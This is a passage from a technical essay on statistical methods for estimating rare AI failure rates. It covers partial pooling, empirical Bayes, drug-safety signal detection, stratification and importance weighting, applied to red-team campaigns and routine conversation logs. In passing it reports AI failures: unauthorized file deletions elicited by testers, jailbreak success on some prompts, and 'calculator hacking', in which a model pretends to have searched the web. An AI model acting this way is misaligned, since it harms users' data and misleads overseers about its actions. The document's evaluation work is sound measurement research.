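logit(pⱼ) = μ + cⱼ

logit(qⱼ) = μ + cⱼ + δⱼ, with δⱼ ~ Normal(δ, ω²).

The offset δⱼ measures how much easier a failure is to produce when skilled testers are trying. For file deletion, the offset calculated from the raw figures is about 8.1, which multiplies the odds of failure by more than 3,000. Across categories, the offsets have average δ and spread ω.

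How much the campaigns affect the routine estimate depends on what the evaluator knows about the offset δⱼ. With a flat prior on δⱼ, they have no effect. The campaign estimate is 25% and the routine estimate is 1.2 per 10,000, the same as if the evaluator had analyzed the two sources separately.

| Place for the 12 campaigns | Routine deletion rate | Campaign success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | 1.2 per 10,000 | no estimate |
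| Extra trials in the category | 3.6 per 10,000 | no separate estimate |
| A 21st group, prior fixed | 1.2 per 10,000 | 0.14% |
| Own offset, flat prior | 1.2 per 10,000 | 25% |

Suppose the evaluator has learned from earlier releases that the offset averages about 6, with a standard deviation of 1. For a category with a routine rate of 1 in 10,000, campaigns would then typically succeed about 4% of the time. The observed success rate of 25% suggests that the routine rate is higher, so the estimate rises from 1.2 to about 2 per 10,000. If the usual offset is instead 8.1, a 25% success rate is what the routine data would lead the evaluator to expect, and the estimate stays near 1.2. If the offset averages 6 but has a standard deviation of 3, the estimate rises only to about 1.4. As with the likelihood ratio for campaigns, the three deletions are informative only to the extent that the evaluator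 knows how often such campaigns usually succeed.

For these reasons, the offset seems to be the only defensible design among these. Its weakness is that data from a single red-teamed category can't identify both δ and ω. Unless testers attack several categories or past releases supply the missing data, the hierarchy adds little beyond keeping the two estimates separate.

### Are the categories exchangeable?

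Partial pooling assumes that the category rates are *exchangeable*, meaning that shuffling the category labels would not change the evaluator's beliefs about the rates. The rates can differ widely, but the evaluator must not know anything in advance that sets one apart from the rest. This assumption combines several premises, and an evaluation can satisfy some of them but not others.

Failure rates are rarely exchangeable across behaviors, because the behavior labels usually carry information about the rates. *Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026) tested 24 models on 904 scenarios covering 37 behaviors and scored each response from 1 to 5. The average score over all models was 2.56 for protecting privacy and 4.83 for evaluation awareness. These averages give reason to expect more failures in the first behavior than in the second, and shrinking both towards a common value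 would discard that information. The usual fix is to include the known difference in the model as a predictor, so that only the unexplained remainder has to be exchangeable. The adversarial offset is a fix of this kind, because the evaluator knows in advance which trials were attacks.

Pooling assumes that failure counts mean the same thing in every category. If the judge misses far more failures in one category than in the rest, that category's count will be too low. The hierarchical model will then underestimate the failure rate in that category and pull down the estimates for the others.

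**A single distribution describes all the rates.** Forty failures could come from 20 categories with about 2 each, or from 15 categories that never fail and 5 with 8 each. In the second case, no category has a rate near the average of 2 per 10,000, so a strong prior would shrink every estimate towards a value that fits none of them. The Beta(0.5, 2499.5) prior handles this case fairly well because it puts most of its mass near zero and has a long tail. A normal distribution on the logit scale with a small τ would handle it badly.

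Deleting files and overwriting a database surely have more in common with each other than either has with flattering the user, but a model with a single level of pooling assumes that no categories are more closely related than others. An extra level for families of behavior can represent these similarities, as Luettgau and colleagues did with domains and benchmarks. However, with 20 categories in five families, there are only five families from which to estimate how much families differ.

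The binomial likelihood also assumes that trials within a category are exchangeable, but test prompts often break this assumption. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* describes a statistical model that clusters prompts by meaning, gives each cluster one shared success rate and treats the number of clusters as unknown. On four attack benchmarks, with two small open language models, this clustering reduced the average prediction error by 4% to 73%. The paper also found that treating prompts as independent overstated the number of independent samples by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6.

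In that work, the weighting of clusters and the choice of prior both matter for rare failures. The model weights clusters equally, whatever their size, so it estimates the failure rate under a different distribution of inputs from the original benchmark. For one model and attack, the estimated success rate fell from 31% to about 26%. That may be an improvement if the cluster sizes were arbitrary, but it would be a mistake if they reflected how often users send each kind of request. Each cluster starts from a uniform Beta(1, 1) prior, under which a cluster with no failures in 25 runs still gets an estimate of 1/27, or 3.7%. In a comparison that put every prompt in its own cluster, the estimate on one benchmark rose from 4% to 7%. For failures at 1 in 10,000, such a prior would far outweigh the data.

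### Do behaviors vary together?

Exchangeability permits borrowing information across behavior categories, but it doesn't guarantee that the information will be useful. If a model's record on honesty is unrelated to its record on file handling, a good result in one is no reason for confidence about the other.

Petrova and Burden computed the correlation between each pair of behaviors across the 24 models, and 95% were positive, with a mean of 0.54. A single underlying factor accounted for 60.2% of the variance in scores, about eight times as much as the next one. They compare this factor to the general factor in human intelligence tests. The clearest exception was self-preservation, which had a slightly negative relation to the factor.

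This supports pooling over behaviors, though only of a specific kind. Before extracting the factor, Petrova and Burden standardized the scores, which removes the differences in average level between behaviors. A model that does worse than other models on one behavior tends to do worse than other models on the rest. It does not follow that one model has similar failure rates in all its categories. The finding fits a hierarchy with several models i as well as several categories j:

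logit(pᵢⱼ) = μ + cⱼ + gᵢ + eᵢⱼ,

where cⱼ is how failure-prone a category is for models in general, gᵢ is how failure-prone model i is overall, and eᵢⱼ is whatever is peculiar to that model in that category. The general factor suggests that gᵢ is substantial. It also leaves plenty of room for eᵢⱼ: a correlation of 0.54 means that the score on one behavior predicts only about 29% of the variance in another.

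An evaluator with data on only one model cannot separate these terms. The 20-category example shrinks the file-deletion estimate towards the same model's results in other categories, which the factor analysis doesn't directly justify. Shrinking it towards the file-deletion value predicted from the model's overall results would be better supported, but that prediction requires comparable results for other models.

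The factor warrants caution for other reasons too. Petrova and Burden acknowledge that they have fewer models than behaviors, so the standard checks on whether a sample is adequate for factor analysis don't work. The pattern may exist only because developers train against many bad behaviors at once, in which case it could change if they train differently. The factor scores also correlate at 0.72 with a general measure of capability. Finally, the models were scored from 1 to 5 in scenarios designed to put them under pressure, so the correlations may not hold for failures that happen once in 10,000 ordinary conversations.

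Robustness, which includes resistance to jailbreaks, was the weakest of the six categories for 14 of the 24 models, including the top three. Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the highest scorer overall, averaged 4.88 on safety and 4.03 on robustness. A model can perform very well in general and noticeably worse under attack, which is another reason to give attacks their own term.

### Few groups and the prior on their spread

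The spread τ controls how much the logistic model shrinks, much as prior strength does in the beta form. The two are roughly interchangeable for rare failures. A logit spread of τ around an average rate m has about the same variance as a beta prior with

a = 1/(exp(τ²) − 1) and a strength of a/m.

With m at 2 per 10,000 and 10,000 conversations per category, the choice of τ changes the estimates as follows.

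| Spread τ | Equivalent prior strength (trials) | Estimate after 1 failure (per 10,000) | Estimate after 10 failures (per 10,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | about 500,000 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| 0.5 | about 18,000 | 1.6 | 4.9 |
| 1.05 | 2,500 | 1.2 | 8.4 |
| 2 | about 90 | 1.0 | 9.9 |

The estimate for a category with ten failures could be 2.2 or 9.9 per 10,000 depending on τ, so it matters how well the data can determine τ. With twenty categories, an evaluator can usually distinguish a τ of 0.1, which predicts about three categories with no failures, from a τ of 1.05, which predicts about nine. Two categories provide too little data for this. If one has 1 failure and the other has 4, the counts favor a τ of 0.1 over 1.05 despite the fourfold difference, but by less than 3 to 1, so the evaluator's prior on τ largely determines the result.

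Luettgau and colleagues used a tight prior of this sort in their simplest demonstration, which estimated Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy on 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. Their prior on the spread between the two groups was a half-normal distribution with a scale of 0.1, which made values above 0.2 very unlikely. The estimates were still far apart, at 47% for coding and 84% for reasoning, each about 0.9 from their midpoint on the logit scale. The prior had little influence on either estimate because each group had more than a thousand answers and a success rate far from zero. With two categories that had only 1 and 4 failures, the data would be too sparse to counter the same prior, and the two estimated rates would be nearly identical.

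Pooling had very little effect in that demonstration. The model's 95% interval for coding was 44% to 49%, and an ordinary 95% interval for 47% of 1,257 answers is 44% to 50%. Luettgau and colleagues describe their intervals as wider than the conventional error bars, but they are comparing 95% intervals with bars that show one standard error. The difference in overall accuracy mattered more. Combining all the answers gives about 78%, because most of the questions were about reasoning, while the hierarchical model put the overall figure midway between the two domains. Neither figure is right in general, because the choice depends on how much weight the evaluator wants to give coding and reasoning.

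*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) is an example of partial pooling with scarce data. In this trial, 153 novices did eight weeks of laboratory work, with 77 randomly assigned to use AI models and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. Together, the tasks resembled the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. Only 4 people in the AI group and 5 in the internet group completed the three core tasks, so the AI group's completion rate was 0.79 times the internet group's (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62).

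Results for individual tasks were also inconclusive. The success rate with AI, divided by the rate without it, was 1.05 for pipetting, 1.25 for cell culture, 0.85 for molecular cloning, 1.54 for virus production and 1.58 (interval 0.57 to 4.43) for measuring RNA. After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues fitted a hierarchical logistic model in which the five effects of AI access came from a common distribution and each participant had a personal skill level. The model gave a ratio of 1.32 (interval 0.69 to 2.35) for the core sequence and 1.42 (interval 0.74 to 2.62) for a hypothetical new task of the same type.

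Pooling moved the core estimate from below 1 to above 1. This was possible because the raw ratio was based on nine people, while the model used everyone's results on all five tasks. Both intervals include 1, so the shift hardly reverses the finding, but it shows how much a pooled estimate can depend on the model's structure when successes are few.

Hong and colleagues also checked whether pooling improved predictions by scoring each model on the log probability it gave to results left out of the fitting, where higher is better. The pooled model scored −309.0 and a version with independent tasks scored −310.8, with a standard error of about 16 on each score. Pooling was ahead in all four comparisons by 1.4 to 2.2 points, which is too little to establish that it helped. Accounting for individual skill made a far bigger difference, since models without it scored around −363. With only five groups,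 it is hard to estimate how similar the groups are, and so hard to show that pooling was worthwhile.

The tasks weren't fully exchangeable either. Participants could attempt virus production only after keeping cells alive in the cell-culture task, and the tasks opened at different times. The prediction for a new task also assumes that the new task would resemble these five as much as they resemble one another.

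### Keeping individual prompts separate

Some Bayesian evaluations deliberately avoid pooling. In *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, Kher, Wu and colleagues (2026) run each prompt many times and give its success rate an independent beta prior, so results on one prompt don't affect the estimate for another. They want to describe a fixed set of prompts, so they don't need a common distribution that future prompts might come from. Their paper extends a 2025 workshop paper led by Rachel Longjohn.

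This lets them estimate more than the average. In one case study, they gave GPT-4o mini 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public attack benchmark. They estimated a 90% probability that at least one request had a refusal rate below 2%, meaning an attacker who found it would almost always succeed. On 27 GAIA questions, a single run answered 17 correctly, but repeated runs indicated that only about 6 of the questions had a success rate above 90%.

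A pooled prior would have made the first result look less severe. If a prompt drew no refusals in 50 runs, its estimated refusal rate would be 1/52, or about 2%, under a uniform prior. Under a common prior with an average refusal rate of 95% and a strength of 20 trials, the estimate would be 19/70, or 27%. An evaluator who wants to estimate the refusal rate of the worst prompt should therefore be cautious about pooling it with prompts the model usually refuses.

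With independent priors, every prompt needs its own runs. Kher and colleagues reduce the number of runs by choosing the next prompt after each answer. They pick the one they calculate would most reduce their uncertainty about how many prompts exceed a chosen success rate. The method needed 43% to 44% fewer runs on average on two benchmarks of AI agents. It saved no runs on JailbreakBench with a threshold of 95%, where nearly all prompts behaved alike and many runs went into confirming that they were above the threshold. With thresholds of 80% or lower, it needed 54% to 84% fewer runs, because the runs went to the few prompts whose refusal rates were still uncertain.

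Kher and colleagues name hierarchical modeling as a possible extension. For red-team findings, a compromise would be to pool information across prompts with similar content but treat each prompt that testers found by searching as its own group. Analysts would still need to explain how the testers chose that prompt.

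## Empirical Bayes: learning the prior from the evaluation itself

The numbers in a prior can come from expert judgment, earlier releases of the model, or the evaluation itself. In *empirical Bayes*, the evaluator estimates the prior from the 20 categories and then applies it to those same categories. The simplest version takes a few lines of arithmetic.

### Prior strength from the spread of the counts

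Suppose that nine of the 20 categories have no failures, four have 1 (file deletion among them), two have 2, and the other five have 3, 4, 5, 8 and 12. The counts average 2 and have a variance of 10. If every category had the same true rate, chance alone would produce a variance of about 2, because the binomial variance of a rare failure nearly equals its mean. The other 8 is an estimate of how much the true rates differ. With n conversations per category, an average rate of m and a variance of V between the true rates,

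variance of the counts ≈ n × m + n² × V.

This gives V = 8/10,000² = 8 × 10⁻⁸, so the true rates have a standard deviation of about 2.8 per 10,000. A beta distribution has variance m(1 − m)/(a + b + 1), and for small m the prior strength is therefore about

a + b ≈ m/V = 0.0002/(8 × 10⁻⁸) = 2,500.

The result is Beta(0.5, 2499.5), the weaker of the two candidate priors in the previous section, now supported by some data. As before, it raises the estimate for file deletion from 1.0 to 1.2 per 10,000. The estimate for the worst category falls from 12 to 10.

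Statisticians call this the *method of moments*. Software more often finds the a and b that make the observed counts most probable under the beta-binomial formula. With the average held at 2 per 10,000, these counts are 2.5 times as probable under a strength of 2,500 as under 1,250, and 3 times as probable as under 5,000. The two methods roughly agree, but with only 20 counts, a wide range of strengths remains plausible.

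Correlated prompts can bias either method, because a run of failures from one template looks like a real difference between categories. The prior is then too weak, so the estimates shrink too little.

### A guarantee for the total

The statistician Herbert Robbins gave empirical Bayes its name in the 1950s and showed that the prior doesn't even need an assumed shape. For Poisson counts, which rare failures follow closely, his estimate for a category with k failures is

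(k + 1) × N(k + 1)/N(k),

where N(k) is the number of categories with exactly k failures. File deletion has k = 1, so its estimate is 2 × 2/4, or 1.0 per 10,000. Unfortunately, the category with 12 failures gets an estimate of zero, because no category has 13. The formula works well only with a very large number of groups.

The best-known argument for shrinkage concerns normal measurements. Suppose there are J measurements zⱼ, each scattered around its own true mean with the same known variance σ². Pick any value c in advance. The James–Stein estimator, which Willard James and Charles Stein published in 1961, moves every measurement towards c with the weight

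w = (J − 2) × σ² / Σ(zⱼ − c)².

With three or more means, the expected total squared error is lower than that of the raw measurements, whatever the true means are. It equals

J × σ² − (J − 2)² × σ⁴ × E[1/Σ(zⱼ − c)²],

where E is the expected value, and the subtracted term is always positive. A badly chosen c makes the gain small but never turns it into a loss.

The guarantee covers the total error, not the error for each group. For 20 measurements, each with a variance of 1, shrinkage reduces the total error from 20 to 2 if all the true means equal c. If 19 of them equal c and the last is 10 standard deviations away, the total still falls, to about 17, but the error for the outlying mean rises from 1 to about 3.5. *Selective and marginal selective inference for exceptional groups* (2025) notes that empirical Bayes shrinkage typically suits problems with a composite measure of error over many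 quantities. A safety evaluator, however, often cares most about the one outlying category.

In the 1970s, Bradley Efron and Carl Morris explained James–Stein as empirical Bayes. If the true means come from a normal distribution with mean c and variance A, the best weight on c is σ²/(σ² + A). A is unknown, but the squared distances (zⱼ − c)² average σ² + A, so the spread of the measurements gives an estimate of A, just as the spread of the counts gave an estimate of V. Efron and Morris extended the method to measurements of unequal precision, tried it on baseball batting averages, and proposed *limited translation*, which caps how far any one estimate may move.

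The normal version needs care when failures are rare. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns that confidence intervals based on the normal approximation can be extremely unreliable on small benchmarks. The same problem arises with one failure in 10,000 conversations, where the usual 95% interval runs from about −1 to 3 failures per 10,000. Shrinkage adds another problem if the evaluator estimates each category's variance from its own failure rate. A category with no observed failures then appears to have no sampling error, so its estimate stays at zero, while the category with the most failures appears the noisiest and shrinks the most.

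| Failures in 10,000 | Beta prior from moments | Robbins's formula | Normal, each category's own variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 4.4 | 0 | 3.8 |
| 8 | 6.8 | 0 | 5.0 |
| 12 | 10.0 | 0 | 6.0 |

Estimates are per 10,000 conversations. The normal version halves the worst category's estimated rate only because that category had many failures. The beta-binomial model is safer for counts this small.

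### Shrinking towards a prediction

The group value doesn't have to be the overall average. Fogliato, Akpinar and colleagues (2024), in *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations*, estimated language models' accuracy on narrow topics by shrinking each topic's own accuracy towards a prediction from a regression. The regression used the content of the questions, the model's stated confidence, and indicators for the model and the task. The shrinkage weight for topic g was

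σ²_g/(σ²_g + A),

where σ²_g is the sampling variance of the topic's accuracy and A measures how far the regression misses the true accuracies. To estimate A, they averaged the squared gaps between observed and predicted accuracy, subtracted the sampling variance, and replaced any negative result with zero.

They ran small open models on a range of multiple-choice datasets with 40 to more than 200 subgroups each. For each dataset, they drew 1,000 small samples and compared the estimates with the accuracy on all the questions. The mean squared error of the shrinkage estimates averaged 30% lower than that of the raw accuracies and 20% lower than that of the regression alone. The advantage over raw accuracies was smaller in larger subgroups, falling from 19% with 10 questions each to 14% with 50. On the text-generation tasks of BIG-bench, a large collection of tests, however, shrinkage had 60%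 higher error than the raw scores.

The confidence intervals were about 20% narrower than the ordinary ones, and most covered the truth more than 90% of the time. The target was 95%, but Fogliato and colleagues caution that it applies only to the average over subgroups. With 20 categories, intervals that always cover the truth in 19 and never in file deletion would average exactly 95% coverage. Fogliato and colleagues also advise against minimizing the average error when only some subgroups matter, which is usually the case after a red-team finding.

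Later work has mostly improved the prediction. *Prediction-Powered Adaptive Shrinkage Estimation* (Li and Ignatiadis, 2025) corrects machine-learning predictions against a few trusted labels within each problem, then uses the same predictions as the value to shrink towards. It sets the amount of shrinkage by minimizing an unbiased estimate of the total error.

Pooling by itself may achieve very little. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (Kawano, Li and Parker, 2026) estimated the accuracy of Microsoft's phi-4 on 34 task types from 932 questions, a tenth of the full set. Shrinking towards a common average barely reduced the typical error of 8.2 percentage points. Adding the share of earlier models that had answered each question correctly reduced it to 6.1 points, and grouping the tasks by benchmark reduced it to 5.9. For file deletion, the equivalent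 information would be earlier models' failure rates in the same category. These results support the previous section's suggestion to shrink towards a predicted file-deletion rate instead of the average over 20 unlike behaviors.

Kawano and colleagues also address how to choose between shrunk and unshrunk estimates. Their method leaves out part of the sample, predicts it from the rest, and corrects the score for the noise in the left-out part. In a demonstration on user ratings of chatbot responses, the method used one sample to rank seven estimators in the same order as their true errors. But ratings contain far more information than rare failures do. If an evaluator split the file-deletion conversations into five parts, four of them would contain no failures.

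Evaluators can also borrow information about the judge instead of the failure rate. *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research* (Emmenegger, Stahler and Podimata, 2026) uses other tasks to learn how an AI judge's scores relate to human labels, then corrects the result with human labels from the task of interest. The interval for that task remains valid in large samples even if the tasks have little in common. The method improves on existing ones only when the relation between scores and labels is nonlinear. An evaluator who has to defend a claim about file deletion alone may still prefer this interval to one that is valid only on average across tasks.

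### Screening drug side effects

In safety work, empirical Bayes has been used longest in drug monitoring. William DuMouchel's *Bayesian data mining in large frequency tables* (1999) describes a method, now called the *gamma-Poisson shrinker*, for searching a table with millions of cells, most of which contain a 0 or a 1. Each cell holds the number of reports that mention both a particular drug and a particular side effect.

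Side-effect reports don't reveal how many people took a drug, so the method calculates an expected count from the table itself. In an example from *Drug Adverse Event Detection in Health Plan Data*, seizures make up 1% of all diagnoses and a drug has 800 diagnoses, so the expected number of seizures is 8. The observed count N has a Poisson distribution with mean λ × E, where E is the expected count and λ is how many times as often as expected the drug and event occur together.

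The prior for λ is a mixture of two gamma distributions, which lets ordinary pairs and strong signals have different typical values. Its five parameters take the values that make the counts in the whole table most probable. Combining this prior with a cell's own count gives a posterior distribution for λ. The posterior's geometric mean (EBGM) is the shrunk ratio, and its 5th percentile (EB05) is a cautious lower value. A common rule is to flag a pair when EB05 is at least 2.

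A single gamma prior with both parameters set to 2, and therefore a mean of 1, shows the effect. The posterior mean is (2 + N)/(2 + E), where N is the observed count and E is the expected count. One report where 0.0001 were expected has a raw ratio of 10,000 and a shrunk ratio of 1.5. Twenty reports where 2 were expected have a raw ratio of 10 and a shrunk ratio of 5.5. EB05 is about 0.4 for the single report and 3.7 for the twenty, so the rule flags only the twenty.

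The real system behaves similarly. The US drug regulator (FDA) describes how a raw ratio of 10,000 from one report shrinks to nearly 1, and credits the method with fewer false alarms. The FDA uses the method routinely, and in the 2010–11 flu season the method alone detected a link between the Fluzone vaccine and fever-related seizures in young children. *Use of Screening Algorithms and Computer Systems to Efficiently Signal Higher-Than-Expected Combinations* (Szarfman, Machado and O'Neill, 2002) reported that only 3.4% of the 1.2 million drug-event pairs in the database produced a signal, though that is still about 40,000 pairs.

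Shrinkage can reduce false alarms but also delay warnings. Hauben and Reich (2004), in *Safety Related Drug-Labelling Changes*, took 136 side effects that companies had added to the labels of 39 drugs in 2001 and checked when a shrinkage method and an unshrunk ratio would have flagged each one. The unshrunk ratio, which compares a side effect's share of one drug's reports with its share of all other drugs' reports, flagged 77 of the 136. The shrinkage method flagged 40, all among those 77. The unshrunk ratio flagged 32 of those 40 earlier, usually by one to five years. Some of the 37 that only the unshrunk ratio flagged were medically serious.

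This is evidence that shrinkage has a drawback, but it doesn't make the unshrunk ratio the better method. The sample contained only side effects that ended up on a label, so it could reveal missed signals but not false alarms. A label change also doesn't prove that the drug caused the effect. Hauben and Reich stress that their results depend on commonly used thresholds, and a lower cutoff for EB05 would have caught more of the 136. Of the 69 cases in which only the unshrunk ratio gave a signal or it gave one first, 24 rested on one or two reports, which shrinkage discounts by design.

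Some analysts therefore run several methods at once. *Temporal and disproportionality analysis of vaccine-associated Guillain-Barré syndrome* counts a signal only when four shrunk and unshrunk measures all exceed their thresholds. This limits false alarms but doesn't reduce delay. In Hauben and Reich's sample, requiring both methods to agree would have left only the shrinkage method's 40 signals. More flexible priors don't clearly solve the problem. According to *A Review of Statistical Methods for Spontaneous Reporting System Data Mining* (2026), models with these priors estimate the size of a signal better than traditional Bayesian models but detect signals about equally well.

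The FDA treats a signal as a reason to review individual cases and does not rely on it alone to establish a cause. An AI evaluator could similarly use shrunk routine rates to decide which of many categories to investigate next. Testers who can reproduce a deletion already have a case to investigate, so a low shrunk rate is no reason to stop investigating it.

### When the estimated prior is uncertain

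Basic empirical Bayes treats the estimated prior as exactly right. For example, *A Nonparametric Bayesian Local-Global Model for Enhanced Adverse Event Signal Detection* (2025) notes that the posterior in the gamma-Poisson shrinker depends on the five fitted parameters of the prior, with no allowance for error in them. Ignoring that error hardly matters with millions of cells, but it can matter with 20 categories.

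In the example, the worst category contributes most of the spread. Without that category, which had 12 failures, the average falls to 1.5 per 10,000 and the prior strength rises from 2,500 to about 4,600. The estimate for file deletion barely changes, but the estimate for the category with 8 failures falls from 6.8 to 6.0 per 10,000. Even if Beta(0.5, 2499.5) were the true prior, the variance of 20 counts would average 10 with a standard deviation of about 8, so another evaluation of the same size could easily produce a very different estimate of the prior strength.

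The estimated variance can also fall to zero. Suppose the 40 failures were spread more evenly, with two categories at 0, five at 1, seven at 2, four at 3, one at 4 and one at 5. The variance of the counts is 1.6, less than expected from chance alone, so the formula gives a negative V. The standard remedy is to set V to zero. That makes the prior infinitely strong, so every category, including the one with 5 failures, gets the same estimate of 2 per 10,000.

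The estimated spread between categories can be zero even when the true rates differ. If the true rates had a standard deviation of 1.4 per 10,000, which corresponds to a prior strength of 10,000, roughly one evaluation in ten would still produce an estimate of zero. A zero estimate also makes the merged result look far too certain, because the model then treats all the variation between categories as chance.

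A fully Bayesian evaluator avoids this by averaging over many possible priors. For the even counts, suppose the evaluator starts with equal belief in prior strengths of 10,000, 20,000 and infinity, and holds the average at 2 per 10,000. The counts are about 4.5 times as likely under infinity as under 20,000, and 22 times as likely as under 10,000. The main benefit of averaging is a more realistic margin of error. The estimate for the category with 5 failures rises only from 2.0 to 2.2, but its standard deviation rises from zero to about 0.7.

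For the original, uneven counts, averaging over strengths of 1,250, 2,500 and 5,000 makes almost no difference. File deletion stays at 1.2 per 10,000 and the worst category at 10.0, with a standard deviation of 2.9 instead of 2.8. Empirical Bayes is a reasonable shortcut when there are many groups and they clearly differ. The full treatment is worth the extra work when there are few groups or the estimated variance is near zero.

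The full treatment still needs a prior on the spread, which matters most when there are few groups. *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation* (Wolbers, Pedrera Gómez and colleagues, 2026) studies drug effects in patient subgroups. A variable such as region typically has only two to five levels, so the paper bases the prior on the effect size the trial's planners expected. In every simulated scenario, shrinkage had a lower mean squared error than separate estimates. Models that pooled all the subgroups at once tended to have the lowest error, but their intervals covered the truth less often than those of models that handled one variable at a time. Averaging over priors therefore doesn't guarantee a valid interval for each group.

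### A prior for the campaigns

An estimated prior describes only the kind of trial that produced it. An experiment by Kawano and colleagues suggests that biased sampling alone can distort it. They made responses that users had rejected about twice as likely to be sampled as other responses, then analyzed the samples as if they were random. The bias persisted as the samples grew, and the 95% intervals contained the true value far less than 95% of the time. Routine conversations that reach graders through complaints or automated flags would distort an estimated prior in the same way.

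For red-team campaigns the mismatch is far larger, and a million more routine conversations would only make the routine prior more precise. Campaigns in other categories could supply a suitable prior. Suppose testers ran 12 comparable campaigns in each of the 20 categories, and the number of successes averaged 1 with a variance of 3. Success is no longer rare, so the calculation needs the exact beta-binomial variance,

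n × m × (1 − m) × [1 + (n − 1)/(a + b + 1)].

With n = 12 and m = 1/12, the prior strength is about 3.8 campaigns. This gives file deletion a shrinkage weight of 0.24, which lowers its estimated success rate from 25% to 21%. The routine prior lowered it to 0.14%.

This would take 240 campaigns instead of 12, all run with similar skill and effort. Testers would also have to attack every category or a random selection of categories. If they attacked only the categories that already looked weak, the prior would describe weak categories, and the estimates for the rest would be too high.

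## Correcting for how red-team cases were chosen

Shrinking the rate for the file-deletion campaigns towards the rates for other campaigns lowers it from 25% to 21%, but this is still a rate for inputs that testers selected. Converting it to a deployment rate requires knowing what share of real traffic resembles those inputs.

### Splitting traffic into kinds of situation

The simplest correction is *stratification*. The evaluator divides all traffic into non-overlapping kinds of situation, called strata, estimates a failure rate for each, and calculates

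deployment rate = Σ (share of traffic × failure rate).

Suppose 1 conversation in 100,000 resembles the red-team scenarios, and 25% of those conversations end in an unauthorized deletion. Those conversations add 2.5 deletions per million conversations (0.00001 × 0.25). A random sample of 10,000 conversations from routine use would contain none of them about 90% of the time (0.99999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰).

| Share of traffic like the red-team scenarios | Deletions added per million | Chance that 10,000 routine conversations include none |
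|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 0.025 | 99.9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2.5 | 90% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 250 | 0.005% |

For comparison, the one deletion in 10,000 routine conversations suggests a rate of 100 per million. The red-team scenarios would add that much only if they made up 1 in 2,500 conversations.

The 25% is also uncertain, but less so than the share. With 3 successes in 12 runs, the 95% interval is about 5% to 57%, a tenfold range, whereas a guess about the share could easily be wrong by a factor of 1,000. After a dozen campaigns, an evaluator who wants a deployment rate would probably learn more by measuring the share than by running more campaigns. Measuring the share doesn't require any failures. If it is 1 in 100,000, a log of 10 million conversations should contain about 100 matches, which is enough to estimate the share to within about 20% if people check the matches.

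The evaluator should also check whether the one routine deletion happened in a situation like the red team's. If it did, the assumed share is probably too low, because a share of 1 in 100,000 gives only a 2.5% chance of seeing such a deletion in 10,000 conversations.

The 25% failure rate within the stratum also needs care because it is a rate per campaign, and an ordinary user who stumbles into the same situation won't keep trying until the model fails. It would be safer to estimate the rate by running the model on matching conversations drawn at random from the logs.

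*CART* (2026), which describes an adaptive automated red-teaming system, reports the proportion of its tests that fell in each risk category. It warns that these proportions show where the search directed its tests and do not estimate real-world prevalence. One category, exposure of the model's identity, got fewer tests but had the highest failure rate. The overall failure rate of such a run therefore depends partly on how the search divided its tests among categories.

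### How well selected prompts predict deployment

OpenAI has tested whether prompts chosen for their difficulty can predict failure rates after release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took a uniform sample of real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next response. They used the failure rate in these responses as their forecast and compared it with forecasts from OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", real user prompts that had made earlier models misbehave.

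Among behaviors whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction of change 92% of the time and the challenging prompts 54%, barely better than chance. Williams and colleagues also corrected the challenging-prompt results by fitting the relation between test results and real rates for earlier models and applying it to GPT-5.4. The simulation's estimates were still closer to the real rates in six of nine categories. Nine categories is a small sample, but the result suggests that selected prompts can predict deployment rates poorly even after calibration.

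Forecasts can be inaccurate even when the prompts are representative. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was about as accurate as assuming that nothing had changed since the previous model, mainly because many rates had barely changed. Its worst error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000, and the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues trace most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, such as in how tools respond. Matching the traffic shares doesn't correct for changes in the model's behavior caused by these differences.

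They also point out that a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in a simulation of 1 million. They suggest oversampling the situations where failures are more likely and then correcting for the bias.

### Importance weights

Stratification applies one correction to a whole group of inputs. *Importance weighting* applies a separate one to each input. Let D(x) again be the share of deployment trials that use input x, let e(x) be its elicitation probability, and let Q(x) be the probability that the test uses it. Multiplying and dividing by Q(x) gives

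p(D) = Σ D(x) × e(x) = Σ Q(x) × [D(x)/Q(x)] × e(x).

The ratio w(x) = D(x)/Q(x) is the importance weight. The second sum is an average over test inputs, so the evaluator can estimate it from n test trials:

estimate = (1/n) × Σ w(xᵢ) × fᵢ,

where fᵢ is 1 if trial i failed and 0 otherwise. If the test uses an input 1,000 times as often as users do, a failure on that input counts as a thousandth of a failure.

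The estimate is unbiased, meaning correct on average over repeated tests, only if Q(x) is above zero for every user input x that can cause a failure. This is the *support condition*. If testers write only in English, the estimate excludes failures that occur only in other languages, however many prompts the testers try.

Even when the condition holds, the estimate can be very noisy. Its variance is

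(1/n) × [Σ D(x)² × e(x)/Q(x) − p(D)²],

which becomes large when users often send a failing input that the test rarely includes.

Suppose an evaluator runs 10,000 trials, half in situations like the red team's and half in ordinary ones. Situations like the red team's make up 1 in 100,000 real conversations, and the model fails in 25% of them. In ordinary situations it fails 1 time in 10,000. The weights are 0.00001/0.5 = 0.00002 for the red-team-like trials and about 2 for the ordinary ones. The red-team-like trials should produce about 1,250 failures, which together add 2.5 per million to the estimated failure rate, while a single failure in an ordinary trial adds 200 per million.

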